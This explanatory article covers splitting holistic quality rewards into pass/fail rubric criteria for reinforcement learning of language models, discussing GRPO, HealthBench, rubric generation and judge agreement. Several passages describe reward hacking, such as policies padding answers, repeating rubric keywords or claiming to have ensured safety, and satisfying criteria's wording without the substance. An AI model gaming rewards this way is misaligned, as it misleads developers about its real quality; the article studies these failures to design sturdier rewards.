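# Splitting a holistic quality reward into pass/fail criteria in reinforcement learning for language models

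## From an overall score to pass/fail criteria

After a large language model has learned to predict text, developers use reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to make its answers more useful, more accurate or safer. The model in training, called the *policy*, writes several responses to a prompt. Each response receives a numerical score, the *reward*, and training makes responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely. In early work on chat assistants, the reward usually represented overall quality. Since 2022, researchers have increasingly calculated it from a list of yes/no requirements, hoping to make training easier to steer and the reward harder to exploit.

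For a maths problem with a known answer, a few lines of code can supply the reward. No such program can tell whether advice about a fever is good, so developers use a reward model or a judge. A *reward model* is a neural network trained on human comparisons of responses to predict which response a person would prefer. A *judge* is a language model that receives the prompt, the response and some instructions, and returns a score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) presents human feedback as a way for people to define the goal through their reactions in the many tasks where nobody can write down a formula for success.

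Feedback doesn't remove this difficulty. A rater's approval after a minute's reading and a judge's impression usually correlate with quality, but neither is quality itself. For example, the quality of medical advice depends partly on what happens to the patient afterwards, which no judge sees. Training optimizes the measurement, and continues to do so after the measurement stops tracking quality. The result is called *reward hacking*, where the training reward rises while the quality it stands for stays flat or falls. Kaufmann and colleagues cite agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points, and others that collected intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal. For text, *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists long, low-substance answers that pass for complete ones.

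### How a reward becomes an update

Most of the experiments on yes/no criteria use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses the group's own average as the expectation. Each response then gets an *advantage*:

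advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a judge rates four responses to one question 8, 6, 6 and 4 out of 10. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is √((4 + 0 + 0 + 4) / 4) = 1.41. Dividing each score's distance from the mean by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update makes the first response more likely and the last one less likely, and the middle two contribute nothing. Some software divides by three instead of four when it computes the standard deviation, which changes ±1.41 to ±1.22. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things the estimate depends on. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the policy and adds a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

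The advantages depend only on differences within the group. Ratings of 5, 3, 3 and 1 would have produced the same advantages, so a policy whose responses are all poor is still trained towards the least poor. If all four ratings are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing about quality from the group. Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, ratings of 6.1, 6.0, 6.0 and 5.9 also yield +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. A difference of a tenth of a point, which may be only noise in the judge's ratings, then has the same effect as a difference of two points.

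The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a related effect of dividing by the standard deviation when rewards are pass/fail. Questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong produce larger advantages. If one response in four earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the successful response gets an advantage of +1.73. If two in four succeed, each successful response gets +1.

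In the basic version of GRPO, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response receives the same advantage. If a response contains one excellent paragraph and one dangerous sentence, training pushes the probability of both in the same direction. Splitting the reward into criteria doesn't change this by itself if a formula then combines the results into one number per response, because that number doesn't show which sentences raised or lowered it.

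### One number or a list of verdicts

A *holistic score* is one number for the overall quality of a response, such as the 8 above. A *rubric* is a list of criteria for a prompt, and a *criterion* is one requirement that a response either meets or fails. The judge gives a separate *verdict*, pass or fail, on each criterion, and a formula turns the verdicts into a reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) places an intermediate form between the holistic score and pass/fail criteria, in which a judge grades each of several dimensions, such as clarity and accuracy, on a scale. The paper calls the yes/no form "atomic" because the judge decides only whether something is true of the response, not how much.

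In an invented example, a parent asks what to do about a small child's fever. The rubric has one essential criterion weighted 3 and four minor criteria weighted 1 each.

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says when to seek urgent care | 3 | pass | fail |
| Recommends fluids | 1 | fail | pass |
| Explains how to take the temperature | 1 | fail | pass |
| Suggests rest and light clothing | 1 | fail | pass |
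| Uses plain language | 1 | fail | pass |

Response A is a terse, jargon-ridden list of the warning signs that should send the parent to a hospital. Response B is a friendly, well-organised page that never mentions them. A judge asked for a score from 1 to 10 might well prefer B, and nobody could tell from its 7 that the warning signs were missing. The rubric records the omission. But if the weights of the criteria each response meets are added up, A scores 3 out of 7 and B scores 4, so the policy still learns to write like B. In *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese medical benchmark, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly object that average rubric scores can reward scattered partial correctness in responses that leave out key safety checks.

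Splitting the score makes the reward easier to understand and adjust. When a response loses reward, a developer can look up which criterion failed, whereas a drop in an overall score from 8 to 6 doesn't show why. A developer who wants more warnings and less padding can add a criterion, delete one or change a weight. Shan and Shao give both reasons, which they call interpretability and controllability, as motives for the method.

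People also hope that criteria are harder to game, but the case for this is less clear. A policy can raise a vague overall score through length, polish or a confident tone, while a criterion such as "says when to seek urgent care" requires one particular thing. That argument is sensible, but a policy can also learn to fake the particular thing a criterion requires. Resistance to gaming isn't among Shan and Shao's main motives (their third is that models can generate and refine rubrics themselves), though they remark that fine-grained checklists can give denser feedback "for robustness". They also describe policies that repeat a rubric's keywords without doing the underlying work, for instance by stating that they have ensured safety.

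### Where the idea came from

In an early case, Glaese, Trebacz and colleagues built a separate reward model for rule-following, the "Rule RM", for DeepMind's dialogue agent Sparrow (*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, 2022).

A few months later, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave written principles to a model instead of a human rater in *Constitutional AI*. They kept human labels for helpfulness, but a language model produced all the harmlessness labels by answering multiple-choice questions about which response was better. They trained a preference model on the mixture and ran reinforcement learning against it as before. The principles were explicit, but the reward was still holistic because the policy received a single number from the preference model rather than a verdict on each principle. It was also unclear whether a longer list of principles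 would be better. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) examined whether one principle, "do what's best for humanity", could replace many.

Wu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* that a single reward for a long text is a sparse signal, and that human annotators struggle to compare two responses reliably when each has its own mixture of faults. They instead used feedback that records what kind of error occurs and in which part of the text. This divides the assessment by location as well as by error type, whereas a checklist applied to the whole response does not divide it by location.

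The success of automatically checked rewards in mathematics and programming gave researchers another reason to use criteria. Chen and colleagues describe how this success drew attention to the lack of a similar reward for open-ended tasks, which have no answer key. Criteria offered a partial replacement. For example, a judge can check whether an answer about fever names the warning signs, even though no program can check whether the answer is good. In 2024 OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards applied composable written rules to safety training, and from 2025 methods such as Rubrics as Rewards gave each prompt its own rubric. Unlike a fixed constitution, a rubric for one prompt can include facts that would be irrelevant to other prompts, but people or models have to write thousands of these rubrics.

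### HealthBench

The best-known collection of such rubrics is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025 as a test of medical conversation. Each conversation ends with a user's message, and the model being tested writes the reply. According to *Dissecting HealthBench*, 262 physicians across 60 countries developed 48,562 criteria for the benchmark's 5,000 conversations. Zheng and colleagues report a median of 11 criteria per conversation. Researchers have since used HealthBench to measure the effect of training on criteria.

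Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, but never zero. The points are positive if the criterion describes something a reply should do and negative if it describes something a reply should not do. A judge (GPT-4.1 in OpenAI's set-up) decides separately whether the reply meets each criterion. The score is the total points for all criteria met, divided by the total positive points available.

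*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) includes a case similar to the fever question. A clinician reports that a haemophilia patient's joint bleed won't stop and that the blood pressure is still falling. The rubric gives 10 points for an instruction to call for help within the first sentence or two, 7 for mentioning fluid resuscitation and 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor. It subtracts 10 if the reply fails to direct the user to emergency help. The reply mentioned fluids but neither gave a dose nor directed the user to emergency help, so it scored 7 − 10 = −3 out of a possible 25, or −0.12. If it had opened with an instruction to call for help, it would have scored 17 out of 25, or 0.68.

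A reply meets the penalty criterion by making the mistake, so anyone who counts criteria met as successes will get the sign wrong. The physicians also penalized the same omission twice, by withholding 10 points and by deducting 10. A reply that omits the call for help but gets everything else right therefore ends up with 5 points out of 25. The formula itself sets no minimum, and Zheng and colleagues call it "compensatory" because points earned in one place can make up for points lost in another. In this rubric, the points the physicians assigned make the omission harder to offset.

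Descriptions of the scoring differ on when negative scores are raised to zero. Ravichandran and colleagues do this for each reply. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a UK government re-implementation, lets single replies go below zero and clips only the average, as does *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026). This matters if the score is used as a reward, because clipping each reply gives a bad answer and a much worse one the same zero, so GRPO does not favor the less bad one.

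Most of the criteria describe content that a response should include. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which applied HealthBench rubrics to Google's AI Overviews, counted 28,962 criteria for content to include and 12,218 for content to avoid. Completeness is the largest category in the whole benchmark, with 39% of criteria, followed by accuracy with 33%. A model can therefore raise its score considerably by including more relevant content. Later work often uses two subsets: HealthBench Hard, with 1,000 difficult conversations, and HealthBench Consensus, with 3,671 conversations and 34 criteria on which physicians had agreed.

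Physicians can agree on a criterion and still disagree on whether a reply meets it. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 physician verdicts on those 34 criteria and found disagreement in 22.5% of cases. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. Its macro F1, which gives equal weight to accuracy on "met" and "not met" verdicts, was 0.709 out of 1. *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the check on a sample and got 0.707.

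Scores from different judges are harder to compare. With the smaller GPT-4o mini as judge, Inspect Evals reproduced OpenAI's score of 0.32 for GPT-4o but gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.22 instead of 0.16. On a sample of 250 hard conversations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.205, compared with the 0.02 OpenAI had reported. The sample may explain some of that gap, but the gap is so large that much of it is probably due to the judge. A gain of a few points after training is evidence of improvement only if the same judge scored the model before and after.

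The score may also be a poor measure of medical skill. In OpenAI's own figures, as listed by Inspect Evals, physicians who wrote replies without AI help scored 0.13, well below GPT-4o. On Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, physicians' written answers met only 34% of the criteria that other physicians had set. The physicians probably scored low because they left out items on a list they had never seen, whereas a policy in training is rewarded for including every item.

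## Writing criteria that can be enforced

Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria by hand for each conversation. Few training projects can do this, because a policy may need rubrics for tens of thousands of prompts. Chen and colleagues describe several ways of dividing the work between experts and models. Experts wrote some legal and financial rubric collections without help from a model. In other cases, a model drafts the criteria and experts correct them, or a model writes them alone.

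The steps are much the same whoever writes the criteria. The writer reads the prompt, often with a reference answer, and lists what a good response would contain as separate requirements. Each requirement gets a weight, or a label such as "essential" or "pitfall" that developers later convert into a weight. A pitfall is a mistake the response should avoid, such as recommending aspirin for a child with a fever.

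### How RubricHub generates a rubric

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, generated rubrics for about 110,000 prompts in medicine, science, writing, instruction following and chat. They start by giving a strong model the prompt, a reference answer and a set of rules. The model must write between 3 and 25 criteria, each with a weight from 0 to 10. Each criterion should check one thing, refer to details of the question and avoid vague words such as "good". They include the reference answer because models that see only the prompt tend to write generic or irrelevant criteria.

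Any single model overlooks some criteria, so several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, write criteria for the same prompt. A model is then prompted to merge the lists, combining two criteria only if they mean exactly the same thing. For example, "code compiles" and "code compiles without warnings" both stay on the list.

The last stage makes the rubric harder. A model compares two responses that already score well and writes stricter criteria that the better one should pass and the other should fail. A check that some code is correct might become a check that it handles a particular edge case within a given running time. Without this stage, a policy that already met the basic criteria would get nearly the same reward for every response. The finished rubrics average more than 30 criteria for medical and writing prompts, and even the large model Qwen3-235B scores only about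 0.6 out of 1 on them.

Li and colleagues trained the same model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on rubrics from successive versions of the process to see what each stage contributes. They tested the resulting models on two medical benchmarks, HealthBench and LLMEval-Med.

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 22.8 | 50.3 |
| One model, simple prompt | 60.9 | 71.7 |
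| Rules and reference answer added | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| Several models' criteria merged | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| Stricter criteria added | 66.2 | 79.5 |

Most of the gain came from training on any rubric. The three refinements together added 5.3 points on HealthBench, and with one score per setting, a step of 1.2 points could be noise. In another comparison, only the rubrics in the older Rubrics as Rewards collection were replaced, and the HealthBench score rose from 47.7 to 62.1. That 14.4-point gain is much larger than the combined effect of the refinements, so a simple prompt to a recent model may already fix much of what was wrong with older generated rubrics.

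### What makes a criterion enforceable

Models don't always follow the rules they are given for writing criteria. In one of RubricHub's medical examples, a patient asks why their foot turns red when it is on the floor after ankle surgery. One criterion, worth 9 points, combines two requirements by asking the response to advise telling the surgeon at the next visit and calling sooner if warning signs appear. The judge is instructed to pass a criterion only if the response meets every part of it, so a response that gives half of this advice earns zero, as does one that gives none. A developer also can't tell from the failed verdict which half was missing.

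A judge should also be able to reach the verdict from the response and the text of the criterion. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, call such a criterion self-contained, meaning that it states any facts or values the judge needs. Shan and Shao describe a system in which the vague criterion "Ensure mathematical accuracy" became "The answer is 144, derived from perimeter 48". The judge then only has to compare the response with the stated answer instead of solving the problem itself. However, the writer of the criterion now has to get the answer right, because if it is actually 146, training will push the policy towards a wrong answer.

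A criterion can meet both of these conditions and still be useless for training. If every response in a group passes "is written in English", the criterion adds the same amount to every reward and has no effect on the advantages. *CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) estimates separately whether judges apply a criterion consistently and whether it tells systems apart. Its experiments cover evaluation, not training. On one benchmark, removing criteria that judges applied inconsistently raised agreement with human verdicts from 0.604 to 0.743 (kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). On one set of financial tasks, 49 well-chosen criteria ranked the systems as accurately as 131 had.

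Some criteria are worth keeping even though the policy always passes them. If all its answers about fever already say when to seek urgent care, a criterion that checks for this provides no training signal for now. But if the criterion is removed, the policy could stop giving this advice during later training and lose no reward.

Criteria written for a particular prompt usually separate responses better than general ones. *RubricRAG* (2026) tested human-written rubrics at several levels of detail and found that the prompt-specific ones more often ranked a human-written response above a bad one. A model given randomly chosen rubrics wrote the bad responses, so they were probably easy to spot.

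### What happens to "clear and safe"

Suppose a developer wants answers to the fever question to be "clear and safe". A judge can't apply that phrase consistently, so the developer replaces it with four criteria:

| Criterion | What a passing response can still get wrong |
|---|---|
| Says when to seek urgent care | Buries this under a page about blankets |
| Does not recommend aspirin | Recommends an ice bath |
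| Explains every medical term it uses | Gives the steps in a confusing order |
| Has no sentence longer than 25 words | Contradicts itself two sentences later |

The original phrase covered every fault in the right-hand column. The developer can add a criterion about ice baths, but the list will only include dangers that somebody thought of. Clarity suffers more than safety because it depends on how the parts of an answer fit together, and each criterion applies to one part. The new criteria can also fail good answers, since some 30-word sentences are clear.

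But keeping the broad phrase makes verdicts less reliable. Shan and Shao cite only moderate agreement between judges and people on broad qualities such as helpfulness, with a rank correlation of 0.3 to 0.4, even when the instructions describe each level of quality. A reasonable compromise is to keep one broad criterion, such as "a parent could act on this advice without asking anything further", alongside the specific ones and accept its noisier verdicts.

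### Criteria for programs and criteria for judges

A few lines of code can check the limit of 25 words per sentence, but deciding whether a response explains its medical terms requires a judge. Li and colleagues divide their criteria this way, using a program to check format and word count and a language model to assess qualities such as tone or depth of reasoning. Both return 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and all the results go into the same weighted sum.

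A program that checks a criterion takes little compute, gives the same verdict every time and isn't affected by a confident tone. Programs are most useful for code, where tests can run the answer and check whether it works. In ordinary prose, they can mostly check only surface features. A program that looks for the word "thermometer" would pass "you don't need a thermometer" and fail a good description of how to use an ear probe.

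### Overlapping criteria and fragments

The ankle rubric also rewards some content more than once. One criterion gives 10 points for naming blood flow under gravity as a likely cause of the redness, and another gives 8 for describing how blood pools under gravity. A single good paragraph could earn both. Warning signs come up in three more criteria, worth 28 points together. That total results from the overlap, though warning signs may deserve it. RubricHub's merging rule keeps such criteria separate because they don't mean exactly the same thing.

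Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, show mathematically why overlap matters. They treat each criterion as a noisy vote on which of two responses is better. In slightly simplified form, their limit on the chance that the weighted vote picks the wrong response is

P(error) ≤ exp(−½ (wᵀμ)² / (wᵀΣw))

Here w holds the weights, μ measures how strongly each criterion tends to favour the better response, and Σ records how noisy the criteria are and how far their errors coincide. Now take m criteria with equal weights, the same strength μ, the same noise variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between the errors of any two. The fraction becomes

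(μ² / σ²) × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the errors are independent (ρ = 0), ten criteria are worth ten times as much as one. If ρ is 0.5, ten are worth only 10 / 5.5 = 1.8 times as much, and twenty only 1.9 times. A longer list therefore helps only if the new criteria add information. The calculation also assumes that every criterion tends to favour the better response.

Splitting can go too far even when the criteria don't overlap. A writer might turn "says when to seek urgent care" into eight criteria, one for each warning sign. A response could then earn most of the credit by mentioning stiff necks and rashes in passing, without telling the parent to go to a hospital. The eight criteria may also outweigh everything else in the rubric. Shan and Shao warn that finer criteria give denser feedback but may miss the response's overall quality.

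Shen and colleagues automated the splitting and pruning of criteria. A model writes initial criteria after reading the prompt and eight sample responses. If more than two of the eight satisfy a criterion, the model breaks it into narrower ones. One filter discards criteria that favour a response from a weak model (Llama 3 8B) over a response from a stronger one (GPT-4o), and another removes near-duplicates. The cycle ends once the filters have rejected more than 15 proposed criteria. The first filter can discard valid criteria, because the weak model's response is sometimes better in one respect, such as being shorter.

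A final step reduces the weight of criteria that tend to pass and fail together. For example, suppose three criteria are equally variable, two of them have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, and the third is independent. The formula then gives weights of about 0.75, 0.75 and 1. The formula uses only sample verdicts, so nobody has to label which responses are better.

One test of the rubrics used 350 pairs of responses from JudgeBench, which measures how often a judge picks the better response of a pair. GPT-4o was right 55.6% of the time with no rubric. With a rubric written from the prompt alone, its accuracy fell to 42.9%, worse than guessing. It reached 66.8% when the rubric's writer had seen sample responses, and 73.3% with the full method, which increased the average rubric from 7.4 criteria to about 20. Weighting the criteria equally gave 70.0%, so most of the improvement came from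 the criteria rather than their weights. Some of it may also have come from the sample responses, half of which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote, because a rubric can give GPT-4o a correct solution it wouldn't have found.

When Shen and colleagues used these rubrics for reinforcement learning, the training reward of the small model Qwen3-4B rose by up to 160%, compared with about 10–20% for earlier kinds of rubric. These percentages are hard to compare because a policy starts with a lower score under a stricter rubric and so has more room to improve. The trained models' gains on HealthBench Hard and on BiGGen Bench, a general test with its own criteria, are more convincing.

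Yang and colleagues later reran the equal-weights version on nine sets of response pairs. On JudgeBench's reasoning questions, it picked the better response 67.8% of the time, compared with 53.7% for rubrics that a model wrote directly from the prompt. But it scored lower than those rubrics on a set of safety questions (80.9% against 89.9%), both chat sets and one coding set. Splitting and filtering seem to help most when a response is right or wrong for reasons that can be checked.

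### Repairing a rubric before training

None of these steps tests whether a bad answer could pass the whole rubric. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France and then places it in Asia. The rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the response gets full marks. In another, a criterion requires a definition of convergence but doesn't include the correct one, so a wrong definition passes.

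RubricArmor looks for gaps in a rubric before training begins. One model writes an answer that is meant to pass every criterion while failing the task. The judge confirms that it passes. A separate quality judge, which sees neither the criteria nor the scores, then decides whether the alleged fault is real and serious. If it is, another model revises the rubric. The revision is accepted only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model agrees that the valid criteria have been preserved. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted change.

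Averaged over the nine sets, the repaired rubrics picked the better response 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the prompt. The best competing method, ChasingTail, which refines criteria by comparing good responses, reached 74.0%. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible faults instead of writing out an actual bad answer. The rubrics hardly grew, from an average of 4.4 criteria to 4.7 on JudgeBench, so rewording a criterion can improve accuracy as much as adding several.

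Yang and colleagues then trained three small models with GRPO, using rubrics for 2,000 real user prompts. RubricArmor came first in 13 of 15 comparisons, but the size of the benefit varied. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, RubricArmor raised Qwen2.5-3B's length-corrected win rate from 15.6% to 24.3%, while directly written rubrics raised it to 18.2%. The stronger Qwen3-4B rose from 40.0% to 42.4% with RubricArmor, barely ahead of the 41.7% with directly written rubrics.

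They regard the length-corrected results as indirect evidence of less reward hacking, which is fair, since they didn't measure hacking during training. Another weakness is that the same underlying model is used as the attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer, so a fault it can't detect will probably survive every round.

### Revising a rubric during training

A policy in training will produce responses that the rubric's writers did not anticipate. It might start opening every answer with a claim that the advice is complete and medically accurate, and a fixed rubric may have no criterion against that. Online Rubrics Elicitation (Rezaei et al., 2025) adds criteria during training. According to Chen and colleagues, it compares the current policy's responses with those of a reference policy at each step and turns the differences into new criteria.

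DR Tulu, a 2025 research agent, also generates criteria during training. To keep the list from growing without limit, it uses the variance of the criteria's scores to decide which to keep. Li and colleagues list its 8-billion-parameter model at 50.2 on HealthBench and 74.3 on ResearchQA, a test of scholarly questions, but these scores don't show how much the changing rubrics contributed.

*SERPO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses no reference answers or stronger judge. For each prompt, the system stores good, middling and bad responses from the policy. One frozen copy of the starting model proposes criteria that might explain the differences, and another scores the responses against them. A criterion is useful if its scores vary across the stored responses and rank good responses above middling ones and middling ones above bad ones. The system drops any criterion that is among the least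 useful for three rounds in a row.

HealthBench scores rose by up to 20.6 points, but the policy was trained on the benchmark's prompts, though not its rubrics. Across six benchmarks, four of which were not used in training, the average rose by up to 8.1 points. The method is also circular, because it uses the current rubric to pick out good responses and then keeps the criteria that agree with that ranking. If an early rubric favours long answers, the "good" store fills with long answers, and criteria that reward length look useful.

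The main risk of changing the rubric and the policy together is that the target can drift away from what the developers intended while the reward keeps rising. Rewards from different stages of training are no longer comparable, because they come from different rubrics. Drift also weakens the case for criteria as a means of control, since the developer who approved the original list may never have read the current one.

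Shan and Shao point out that a criterion's meaning can shift even when its wording stays the same, either because the judge changes or because the policy learns to satisfy the words alone. They propose scoring a fixed set of responses at intervals and measuring drift as 1 minus the correlation between the new scores and the original ones. Nobody has yet validated the measure, and it can't detect the second kind of shift. If the judge and the wording stay the same, so do the scores of the fixed responses, and the measure is zero however badly the policy games the criterion. People would have to read the policy's new responses to detect this.

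## How reliably a judge gives pass/fail verdicts

A common argument for splitting a score into criteria is that judges answer yes/no questions more consistently than they assign grades. Judges should agree more easily on whether an answer about fever says when to seek urgent care than on whether its safety deserves a 3 or a 4. Most of the evidence supports this, but the best-known comparisons often change something besides the number of possible verdicts.

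### How researchers measure agreement

The simplest measure is the share of verdicts on which a judge and a person agree, but a useless judge can score well on it. Suppose people pass 90 of 100 criteria and fail 10. A judge that passes everything agrees with them 90% of the time but detects no failures.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

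Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each kept the same pass rate but assigned verdicts at random. Here it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, which equals the observed agreement, so kappa is 0.

Macro F1 treats each kind of verdict separately. For "fail", precision is the share of the judge's fails that people also failed, and recall is the share of people's fails that the judge found. F1 combines them:

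F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 for "pass" and the F1 for "fail". The judge that passes everything gets 0.95 for "pass" and 0 for "fail", so its macro F1 is 0.47.

*BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark of Brazilian university entrance questions, shows how much percent agreement and kappa can differ. Two reviewers gave the same verdict on 94.5% of 200 criteria, with a kappa of 0.82. A judge agreed with one reviewer on 89.5% of the criteria and with the other on 87.0%, but its kappas were only 0.69 and 0.64. Its most common error was a *false pass*, which means marking an unmet criterion as met.

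Other judges make the opposite error and fail criteria that should pass. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three judges agreed with 89–98% of the fails that human experts gave but with only 22–49% of the passes. Each judge therefore gave a *false fail* to more than half of the criteria that the experts passed. A single agreement figure for passes and fails combined would hide this difference. According to the paper, the likely reason is that judges and experts treat partly met criteria differently.

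Judges are also less accurate on some criteria than on others, which an average doesn't show. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,486 verdicts on whether responses followed instructions, and classed as hard those that four judges still disputed after looking at each criterion separately. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on true passes and on true fails, was 84% on the easy verdicts and 56% on the hard ones. Guessing would get 50%. OpenAI's o3 did best on the hard verdicts, with 85%, but it was one of the two models that settled the labels for them.

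### Two levels against three

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the most cited evidence for yes/no grading. People wrote 2,593 criteria for 101 research tasks, such as business plans and historical analyses. Three commercial research agents completed the tasks, and nine human annotators graded the resulting 303 reports. Three judges then graded the same reports, marking each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. The table gives each judge's macro F1 against the annotators, with the range across the three agents.

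| Judge | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.72–0.73 | 0.54–0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72–0.74 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.72–0.76 | 0.56–0.57 |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell systems apart. However, their two-level figures come from relabelling every "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", not from asking the judges a yes/no question. Relabelling removes any disagreement in which a person chose one of these labels and the judge chose the other. It also makes a high macro F1 easier to reach, since random guessing scores about 0.33 with three equally common categories and 0.5 with two. The comparison therefore can't show that a judge is more reliable when it has only two options.

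Relabelling partial answers as failures also discards some credit. Gemini's agent scored 0.677 with half credit for partial answers and 0.615 without. Ignoring penalties, this gap of 0.062 means that criteria carrying about 12% of the rubric's weight were partially satisfied, compared with about 16% for Perplexity's agent. The ranking of the three agents did not change, but the difference between a half-finished answer and a missing one would be useful in training.

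The wording of the criteria mattered as much as the number of levels. Adding a few short examples to each criterion raised two-level agreement by 0.01 to 0.03. When a language model expanded the criteria with qualifiers and examples, agreement fell by about 0.2, which would cancel the gain from dropping the middle level.

### Why fewer levels raise agreement

Suppose two judges rate five responses from 1 to 5. The first gives 5, 4, 4, 2 and 1, and the second gives 4, 5, 3, 2 and 2. They give the same score to only one response, but if 3 or more counts as a pass, they reach the same verdict on all five.

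Most of the judges' disagreements were between neighbouring grades on the same side of the cut-off. Pass/fail verdicts hide these disagreements without making the judges more accurate. They also hide the fact that both judges preferred the first response to the third. Those two responses would now get the same reward from this criterion, so under GRPO it would not teach the policy to favour the first.

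Pass/fail scoring makes disagreement between judges worse near the cut-off. If the passing score is 3 and two judges rate a response 3 and 2, their one-point difference becomes opposite verdicts. Yes/no questions therefore work best when few responses are borderline, so they suit "gives a specific dose" better than "has a reassuring tone", where responses spread evenly across the range.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) found that, as expected, judges grading exams agreed more on questions with a single two-level criterion, which Lin calls "largely automatic", than on questions with more levels or more criteria. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers rather than from the judges, was 0.983 for the first kind of question and about 0.95 for the second.

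A grading format that spreads scores out can also raise the ICC without making the judges more precise. On exam questions with no published rubric, the ICC was only 0.47, although the judges' scores for the same answer differed no more than on the questions with more levels or more criteria. The judges gave all the answers similar marks, so there was little real variation to detect.

Lin also tested which part of a rubric makes grading reliable. Removing the criteria and their levels but keeping the official answer barely changed the ICC, from 0.88 to 0.89. Also removing the official answer lowered it to 0.63. For questions with a known answer, stating the correct fact in a criterion may matter more than giving the criterion only two levels.

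### Studies that changed the question

Mallinar and colleagues at Google started with the multi-point (Likert) scales that people often use to rate health advice and broke each item into narrower yes/no questions, as Metwally and McDuff (2025) describe in *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models*. Human raters agreed significantly more on the new questions, as measured by the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). Because there were far more questions, a model removed those it judged irrelevant to a given query. The model was right about relevance only 77% of the time, but agreement stayed high, and rating took about half as long as with the original scales.

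The yes/no questions were also better at detecting poor answers. For 141 people with conditions such as diabetes or high cholesterol, the researchers generated one set of answers using their full health data and another with key measurements left out. An automated judge's yes/no scores consistently dropped for the second set, while its Likert scores changed less and not always in the right direction. This is stronger evidence than agreement alone, because the researchers knew which answers should be worse. But the rewritten questions were narrower as well as binary, so some of the benefit probably came from asking about particular measurements.

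*Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the format. Three judges from different companies scored 16 models on 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. Each judge read a checklist and gave either a single score from 1 to 10 or a yes/no verdict on every item. With the single score, the two judges that differed most gave the same rank to only 7 of the 16 models. That rose to 14 with yes/no verdicts, and to all 16 after poor criteria were filtered out. With the single score, the judge from Google's Gemini family ranked a Gemini model first, while the other two judges ranked GPT-5.2 first.

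The perfect score makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the filter used the same judges' verdicts on the same models to decide which criteria to drop. But most of the improvement came before filtering. The researchers didn't compare the verdicts with human ones, so the judges could be agreeing on the wrong order.

The three judges agreed far less on single verdicts than on the ranking of models. After filtering, all three gave the same verdict only 84% of the time. The ranking was stable because each model's score averages 8,408 verdicts, so most errors cancel out. A training reward for one response would be based on only eight or nine verdicts, so errors would affect it more.

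*Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested whether judges could detect known faults in the work of research agents. Fine-grained judging was consistently more accurate than holistic judging. Explicit rubric dimensions helped every judge assess final outputs, by up to 33.7 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They had mixed effects when the judge had to follow the agent's reasoning and tool use over many steps.

### Evidence for graded scales

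*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested a rubric with several criterion formats on 100 invented chatbot conversations. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, matched the reference label 87% of the time on the only yes/no criterion, factual accuracy. On the four graded criteria, such as helpfulness, it matched the label exactly only 38–58% of the time but was within one step 85–93% of the time.

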